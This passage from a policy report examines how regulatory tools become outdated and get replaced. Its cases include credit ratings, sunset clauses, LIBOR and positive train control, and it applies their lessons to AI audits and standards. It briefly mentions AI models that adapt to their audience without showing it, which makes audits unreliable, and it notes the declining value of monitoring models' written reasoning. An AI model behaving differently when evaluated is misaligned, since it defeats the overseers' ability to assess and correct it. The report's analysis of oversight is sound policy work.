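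Until a harmonised standard is available, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, finishing in July 2025, and the European Commission then endorsed it. Its safety chapter calls for outside evaluators to test the most advanced models, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage revisions of the code "as appropriate", so the code, like the EU's compute threshold, has no fixed date for an update.

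### Credit ratings as a warning

American financial rules show what can happen when the law comes to rely on a few outside assessors. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Moody's began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909, and investors could use or ignore them. In 1936 a federal regulator barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to published rating manuals to identify these bonds.

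In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. To stop brokers from shopping around for a generous rating agency, it accepted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The SEC did not define this term, and its staff decided case by case which agencies qualified, starting with Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch. Four others qualified later, but mergers had reduced the number to three again by the early 2000s. Meanwhile, lawmakers and other regulators wrote ratings into their rules for banks, insurers and money-market funds.

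Many borrowers now needed a rating even if investors learned nothing from it. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies were selling "regulatory licenses" as well as information. Borrowers also paid for the ratings, so the agencies had a reason to keep them happy.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top rating to thousands of securities backed by risky home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Regulation was only one cause. The agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once, and banks could take their business to a competing agency. The agencies failed mainly on new products they had little experience with. Their ratings of ordinary company bonds held up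 much better, but the rules often gave both kinds of rating the same weight.

In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to review their rules within a year for references to credit ratings, and to replace any they found. This table shows when the SEC adopted some of the changes.

| Rule | References removed | Time after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified registration of bond sales | July 2011 | 1 year |
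| Capital that brokers must hold | December 2013 | 3 years 5 months |
| What money-market funds may buy | September 2015 | 5 years 2 months |
| Trading during a securities sale | June 2023 | 12 years 11 months |

The work was slow partly because each rule needed another way to measure credit risk. Bank regulators turned to risk classifications from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for foreign government debt. Money-market funds must now judge for themselves whether an investment is safe enough, though they may still consult ratings. The same three agencies still issue well over 90 percent of ratings.

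The Act made rating agencies legally liable for ratings that borrowers quoted in official offering documents, and the agencies responded by refusing permission to quote them. But Congress had left in place an SEC rule that effectively required those documents to disclose ratings for securities backed by car loans and similar debts, so companies could not sell these securities publicly. The day after the Act became law, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not enforce the requirement. They extended this exemption indefinitely in November 2010.

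Neither the accord nor the EU's code limits developers to a short list of approved auditors, so AI auditing has not reached the stage that credit ratings reached in 1975. It could get there gradually. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. If that law required an audit by a "recognised" evaluator, the few organisations that already work with the developers would have a large advantage. A list of approved auditors would do less harm if approvals expired and auditors had to show that they could assess the latest models.

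### Common standards now or later

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have called on every leading AI company to admit evaluators on common terms, in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, evaluators would keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and have no other significant business with the company. They would publish their methods and the terms of their access, and no payment would depend on their findings. The signatories also want companies to admit several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Terms like these would set a minimum standard for the least careful companies, which could otherwise choose the most agreeable auditor.

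Paying evaluators a fixed fee may not be enough to keep them impartial. Credit rating agencies had a reason to please borrowers because they hoped for the next contract, and AI evaluators could have the same reason to please the company that hires them. Hiring several evaluators would help only if the company could not quietly drop the most critical one.

Common standards would also make companies easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise that assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, but few other assessments cover several developers at once. Standards also help with enforcement, because officials can more easily show that a company broke a specific requirement than that it was generally careless. Some businesses want standards so that they know what the law expects. *European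 AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules.

Others want more preparation first. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's blueprint, argues that the blueprint's audits and comparable reports depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to postpone the AI Act's main duties for two years, partly because the guidance was not ready. Trump has resisted new safety rules altogether.

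The strongest technical reason to wait before writing a detailed standard is that nobody knows how to do some parts of an audit reliably. Speaking of models that adapt to their audience without showing it, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Steinhardt was not arguing against standards, but a detailed one written now would probably include tests that are unreliable for such models, and auditors might keep using those tests because the standard required them.

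Standards can also favour established companies. The US government has kept a framework for testing AI models private, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies releasing publicly downloadable models were unsure whether they could submit them. Some feared customers would choose "government-approved" models from larger competitors. An approval can therefore affect the market before any law requires it.

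These concerns apply much more to test methods than to the conditions in the open letter. An auditor will still need independence, access and freedom to publish when today's models are obsolete. Regulators could require those conditions now and put the tests in separate guidance that they replace every few months. The main risk would then be a shortage of qualified auditors, which might leave regulators relying on the same few organisations for every review.

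Waiting would make a common standard harder to introduce. If the companies meet the White House deadlines, by February 2027 each will have its own internal standards, its own auditor and a board committee that expects reports in a particular form. A government that introduced a common standard in 2028 would have to persuade or force all six companies to change.

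## What separated timely replacement from delay

In the older cases, the people responsible had known about the problems for years, so ignorance does not explain the delays. The cases differ more in who could replace the system, who had to pay and whether anything forced a decision by a particular date. This table compares the older cases with the four AI oversight tools.

| Case | What aged | Who could replace it | Who bore the cost | What signalled obsolescence | What set the date |
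|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic control | Parts, support and skills | FAA, with money from Congress | Taxpayers | Missing spares and technicians, outages | FAA plans, repeatedly postponed |
| Nuclear safety controls | Parts and support | Plant owner, with NRC approval | Plant owner | Scarce spares | Owner's schedule and the length of the review |
| Car emissions test | Match with real driving | European Commission and national governments | Carmakers | Road tests and fuel records | No date at first, then a vote after the Volkswagen scandal |
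| SHA-1 on the web | Resistance to attack | Browser makers | Site and device owners | Published attacks | Browser makers' joint schedule |
| Dutch dike tests | Knowledge of dikes and floods | Infrastructure minister | State and water boards | New research and evaluations | Law, every twelve years |
| Training-compute thresholds | Link between computing and ability | European Commission, US state legislatures | Newly covered developers | Leading models below the threshold | No date |
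| Capability tests | Difficulty for the best models | Testers | Testers and their funders | Scores near the maximum | Saturation itself |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | How much the text reveals | Developers | Developers | Less benefit from reading the text | No date |
| Audits and standards | Test methods, as models change | Companies, standards bodies, European Commission | Developers | No agreed signal | Review of European standards at least every five years |

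The three long delays had different causes. The FAA could not manage the work, American plant owners had little reason to apply for digital controls until spare parts ran short, and carmakers and national governments kept delaying Europe's road test for emissions. A legal deadline would probably have helped most with the road test. It would have done little for the FAA, which already had many target dates and missed them.

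Timely replacement seems to depend more on whether those who pay for it can block it than on who they are. Site owners had to replace their SHA-1 certificates but had no vote in the browser makers' decision, while carmakers helped draft the road-test rules that would cost them money.

Testers replace capability tests quickly because they are the first to suffer when a test stops working. The old emissions test caused no such problem for the officials who relied on it, because it still produced a valid approval for every car. A missing spare part is also easier to notice than an inaccurate measurement.

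Nine cases are too few to show which remedies work. But governments have tried most of the obvious ones in other fields, and researchers have studied some of the results.

### Scheduled review

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that routinely update rules as knowledge improves. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch and have a way to gather new evidence for that review. Of the 32 initiatives they considered, most of them in environmental, health and safety agencies, five qualified.

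The researchers excluded more than half of the programmes because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the programmes had led to no substantial changes in the rules. Six of those excluded were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. In other programmes, agencies either changed rules without studying their effects or studied the effects without changing anything. The road-safety regulator, for example, published a series of evaluations of its rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

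The researchers found many of their candidates by asking officials and lawyers for suggestions, so five out of 32 is not a success rate. A review that relied on existing evidence would also have failed their test, however useful. Still, presidents had been ordering agencies to review their old rules since 1978, and only one of those efforts led to a public account of the results.

The most developed of the five programmes covers national air-quality standards, which Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review every five years. The agency has often missed that schedule, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. It still changed its standard for airborne particles three times between 1980 and the study's publication. At first it regulated all suspended particles. When research linked the smaller ones most strongly to disease, it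 switched to particles under 10 micrometres, and later it set a limit for those under 2.5. The agency thus changed which particles it measured as well as the permitted level, whereas European regulators took decades to replace their driving cycle. Congress had also funded a ten-year research programme to support these reviews.

The lawsuits show why a date is useful even when an agency misses it. Opponents can prove in court that five years have passed much more easily than they can prove that a review has become "necessary", the word the EU's AI Act uses for its compute threshold.

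All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide what to do about it. In 1975, for example, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, independent of the transport department. By then, cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s, and critics had accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for all economically significant federal rules, starting with a pilot study. Each agency's inspector general would check afterwards whether the predicted costs and benefits were right.

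McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted such reviews. The officials they spoke to had some good reasons. A rule is harder to enforce if companies expect the agency to soften it soon, an agency that changes its mind can look weak, and staff who re-examine old rules have less time to write new ones. Companies may also prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that upsets their plans. These reasons support limiting scheduled review to fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as air pollution.

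Reviews also need steady funding. American scientists used to update recommended intakes of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. Since their core funding ended in 1995, they have updated them only when they could find enough sponsors for a review.

Even a completed review may change little. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, a commentary on AI law, cites two sets of figures for federal agencies. Between 2001 and 2006, nine agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few. By 2014, a study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that the agencies had revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time. Some of those clarifications were probably trivial, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. Still, the results evidently depend heavily on who is in charge.

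### Sunset clauses

A rule with a sunset clause expires unless it is renewed, whereas a rule under scheduled review stays in force if nobody acts. Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976. By 2014 all but three states had passed one, although five had repealed theirs.

Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 reviews in 11 states. These ended with the elimination of 104 boards or laws, or 21 percent. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104 because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states the share was about 11 percent, and four of those states eliminated nothing in 48 reviews. Texas has a longer record, with 95 agencies abolished since 1977, according to the Texas Sunset Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*

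A board that survives a sunset review may still change. In a small sample of 15 reviews, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes or recommendations and five without. According to a Nevada study they cite, the Texas reviews saved about $784 million over 27 years and cost about $29 million. But another researcher compared state budgets and found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

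Some newer estimates are too large to believe. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) estimates that sunset provisions raised a state's economic output per person by 59.8 percent. Quandt's summary of the research for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, gives about 27 percent within ten years. Either figure would make the review of state agencies one of the most powerful economic policies known. When the researchers used a second method, only Tennessee's result was robust, at about $3,000 per person.

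The summary's findings on timing are more plausible. Gains tapered off about five years after a state adopted its law, perhaps because the first reviews cleared a backlog of useless agencies and the rest then learned how to survive them. If so, a sunset law works more like a one-time clear-out than a way to keep rules current.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares all fifty states and finds that sunset provisions reduce the amount of regulation more effectively than other kinds of review. But reducing regulation does not necessarily bring it up to date, and none of these studies measured whether safety rules were updated as the hazards they covered changed.

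The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme shows the risk of giving safety rules an expiry date. The Department of Homeland Security ran the programme from 2007, requiring high-risk chemical sites to improve their security and check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. On 25 July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it, according to the trade association SOCMA (2023). The Senate did not act, and the programme lapsed within days.

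Four months later, its director described the effects in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023). Inspectors had been visiting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. Officials had also been checking about 9,000 names a month against a watchlist that companies can't access. In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* found that the government still offered companies no way to have staff checked. The agency's workforce for the chemical industry had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year.

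If inspections had continued at the same rate until that audit, inspectors would have made about 6,000 more visits and found gaps on at least 2,000 of them. Nobody can say how many attacks, if any, those visits would have prevented. While the programme ran, the watchlist checks identified more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism.

These standards were not obsolete when they lapsed. They set security goals and left the details to each site's own plan, so inspectors could demand changes as threats evolved. Officials were also preparing stricter requirements for physical security and cybersecurity, but the sunset clause ended that work along with the programme.

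Congress has since let another security law lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other, expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has renewed it only for short periods, in temporary budget laws, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities want an extension until 2035.

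Both parties support a long renewal. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, won't allow one unless it also restricts government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The head of an industry alliance told Roll Call that companies were sharing about as much as before, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also wanted Congress to update the law's definitions to cover attacks on AI models. The expiry date gave Congress an opportunity to do that, but it still hasn't done so more than a year later.

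Whether a sunset clause is worth this risk depends on how often rules outlive their usefulness and how often a legislature fails to renew good ones. Suppose that one rule in five is outdated when its date arrives, and that keeping an outdated rule costs 1 unit. Losing a good rule costs 10 units, and the legislature lets 5 percent of good rules lapse by accident. On average, the clause then saves at most

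0.2 × 1 = 0.2

per rule and costs

0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4.

If losing a good rule did only 2 units of harm, the expected loss would fall to 0.08 and the clause would be worthwhile. That assumption is reasonable for many licensing boards, but not for security at a site that stores toxic gas.

Governments can reduce the danger that a rule will lapse by letting someone other than the legislature renew it. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) describes an order that told agencies to attach expiry dates to certain energy regulations. The agencies can extend a date by up to five years at a time, as often as they like, after taking public comments on the rule's costs and benefits. One senator can't block such a renewal. But an agency that dislikes a rule can let it expire by doing nothing, instead of having to argue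 for its repeal.

### Fixed deadlines

LIBOR was an interest-rate benchmark based on what large banks reported it would cost them to borrow. Contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion once referred to it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). Investigators found that some banks had tried to manipulate it. The banks' reports also couldn't be checked adequately against real loans, because there were too few of the kind LIBOR was meant to represent.

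American regulators warned about both problems in 2013 and 2014. The *ARRC Closing Report* (2023), by the Alternative Reference Rates Committee, which organised the change in the United States, says that most of the market did not take the warnings seriously until July 2017. That month Andrew Bailey, who led Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced that the banks had agreed to keep reporting until the end of 2021 and that he could not guarantee LIBOR would exist after that. The benchmark's weaknesses were already public, but his announcement added a date after which it might end.

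The committee had chosen a replacement for dollar contracts a month earlier, a rate calculated from actual overnight loans. Old contracts were the harder problem because most covered a gap of a few days in LIBOR's publication but had no workable provision for its permanent end. Many floating-rate bonds, for example, would probably have become fixed-rate bonds at the last published LIBOR, and under US law an issuer generally needed every bondholder's consent to change this. For new contracts, the committee wrote standard fallback clauses, which name a replacement rate in advance. New York and then Congress passed laws to supply a fallback for old contracts that had no workable one.

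The deadline was still extended for the dollar, the most widely used currency. According to the FCA, the banks agreed to keep reporting the main dollar rates until June 2023. The regulator then required "synthetic" rates, calculated by a different method, to be published to give people with old contracts more time. The last of these ended on 30 September 2024. The extensions did not undermine the change, because US regulators had told banks not to use LIBOR in new contracts after 2021. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee estimates that the private sector spent billions of dollars and millions of hours on the transition.

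American railways missed their legal deadline for positive train control by five years. The system automatically stops a train before certain accidents, such as a collision with another train or a derailment caused by excessive speed. In 2008, after several accidents, Congress ordered railways to have it working by the end of 2015, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015). The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* gives an estimated cost of about $14 billion, of which the federal government had provided about $2 billion in loans and grants.

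Three months before the original deadline, GAO's *Positive Train Control* reported that 20 of the 29 railways it reviewed expected to finish one to five years late. At a hearing of the U.S. Senate (2018), the committee's chairman recalled reports that no railway could meet that deadline. In October 2015 Congress moved it to the end of 2018. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* explains that railways that met certain conditions by the new deadline could have until the end of 2020.

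GAO found that almost all of the 42 railways concerned took the extra time. This time, the regulator had no power to grant more time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was in operation on all 57,536 miles of track that required it.

The first train deadline was hard to enforce because stopping every railway that missed it would have hurt passengers and shippers across the country, so railways had good reason to expect an extension. The SHA-1 deadline was easier to enforce because browsers could block a website that still used SHA-1 while the rest of the web kept working. LIBOR's end date was believable because it depended more on banks that wanted to stop reporting than on a regulator's willingness to punish anyone.

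The railways also had a harder job than site owners, who can install a new certificate alone. Railways run trains on one another's tracks, so a line with the new system also needs compatible equipment on its neighbours' trains. The conditions attached to the 2018 deadline helped with this, because officials could check each railway's progress before the final date. Although the 2015 deadline failed, railways might have started even later without it.

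### Searching the whole rulebook

A government can also look for outdated rules across all its laws at once. In 2022 Japan began revising roughly 10,000 legal provisions that required old-fashioned methods, such as inspecting a structure by eye, staying permanently on site or attending a course in person. The government also targeted 1,034 rules that required people to submit documents on floppy disks. By mid-2024 it had scrapped all but one, which concerned vehicle recycling.

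American searches have achieved less. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to examine all their existing rules and remove unnecessary burdens. McCray and colleagues report that Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised on the effort, later found it difficult to identify specific changes that resulted. In 2002 the White House budget office announced that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration, but the office had apparently abandoned the exercise by 2004.

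Japan's officials were looking for particular methods, which is easier than looking for "unnecessary" rules. They could find every mention of a floppy disk by searching the text, and few people wanted to defend one. To find unnecessary rules, officials have to judge each rule, and often their own agency wrote it.

But a search for outdated terms would have missed most of the problems in the older cases. The European emissions rules, for example, didn't name any obsolete device. Deleting a requirement also only allows a better method and doesn't make anyone adopt it. An operator who is now allowed to inspect a bridge by drone can keep sending people, and should until someone has shown that the drone finds cracks at least as well.

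### Rules that set goals and rules that name methods

Regulators would need fewer searches of this kind if their rules set goals and left the method open. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes a range of approaches. A prescriptive standard names the methods a developer must use, while an objectives-based standard lists what the developer must achieve. A developer that writes a safety case has the most freedom, because it chooses its own argument and evidence.

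DO-178B, a standard for airliner software, sets 66 objectives for software whose failure could prevent a safe landing and 28 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Developers must review and test their programs, for example, but they can decide how to write them. This freedom helped the standard stay in use from 1992 until its successor appeared in 2012, while programming changed enormously.

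Rushby noted in 2011 that nobody had blamed a crash in passenger service on a software error. That changed with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software followed its specification, but the specification was dangerous. A goal-based rule therefore works only if someone checks that the goals are right.

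Even an objectives-based standard can make new methods hard to adopt. DO-178B lets a developer propose an alternative method if it serves the same purpose as an objective, but mostly leaves those purposes unstated. For example, if an alarm sounds when a cargo hold is both hot and smoky, one objective requires testers to show that changing either condition alone can switch the alarm on or off. Thorough testing is the obvious purpose, but because testers must derive these tests from the written requirements, the objective also forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes parts of the program that no requirement calls for. A new method that only tested thoroughly would lose both benefits, perhaps without anyone noticing. Rushby recommends that standards explain the purpose of each objective.

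Goal-based rules demand more of a regulator. An inspector can check a company's records to see whether it used a named method, but has to understand both methods to judge whether an alternative is equally good. Rushby describes the oversight that DO-178B needs as vast. The FAA relies on manufacturers' own engineers, whom it approves, for much of this oversight. These engineers know the systems better than outsiders would, but they have an obvious conflict of interest.

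A regulator without that expertise may accept a poor argument. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. In finance, an international body of securities regulators published principles for benchmarks, including that a benchmark should rest on an active market. LIBOR's administrator declared that it complied, and so did the administrators of several later alternatives, with support from auditors they had hired. According to the Alternative Reference Rates Committee, the regulators then examined some of those alternatives themselves and concluded that they did not meet key parts of the principles.

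A small agency may therefore do better with named methods that it can check, if it revises them often. A legislature can also combine the two approaches by putting the goal, which rarely needs to change, in the law and letting a regulator list acceptable methods in guidance that it can replace quickly. As with Europe's AI standards, companies will tend to choose a listed method, so the list needs regular review.

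### How far to trust the evidence

From strongest to weakest, the evidence for these practices ranks roughly as follows:

1. Deadlines that someone can enforce by withdrawing the old system. SHA-1 and LIBOR both allow a comparison over time, because the same users who had ignored warnings for years began to move once they had a date. The railways show that a deadline is much weaker when nobody can afford to enforce it.
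2. Scheduled reviews with a date in law, steady funding and separate reviewers. Dutch dike testing and American air-quality standards have both lasted for decades, but many other promised reviews seem never to have happened.
3. Goal-based rules with an expert regulator. Aviation has the best record, but it also has experienced manufacturers, thorough accident investigations and designs that change slowly, so the standard deserves only part of the credit.
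4. Searches of the whole rulebook. Japan's results are impressive as a count of deleted requirements. They do not show whether anything became safer.
5. Sunset clauses. They have attracted the most statistical research, but it concerns spending, growth and the number of boards or rules. The two security laws that lapsed are more relevant to safety, and in both cases Congress lost or weakened a useful protection without improving it.

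Selection bias makes even this ranking uncertain. Auditors investigate programmes that are late or over budget, and journalists write about outages. They rarely report on an agency that replaces its equipment on time. Suppose that 100 agencies each replace a system and 20 finish late. If auditors write about half of the late projects and one in twenty of the others, they will produce ten reports of delay and four of success. A reader of those reports would conclude that 71 percent of replacements run late, when the true figure is 20 percent.

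The bias can also make published schedules look more effective than they are. The encryption and dike cases are well known partly because they had such schedules, and an agency that quietly let one lapse would be harder to find. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee had a related worry that people would underestimate how hard it had been to replace LIBOR because it ended without serious disruption.

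Better evidence would come from tracking similar rules, some with a review date and some without, from the day they took effect. Nobody seems to have done this for safety rules. Agencies could make such a study possible by publishing the planned and actual completion dates of every replacement, including those that went well.
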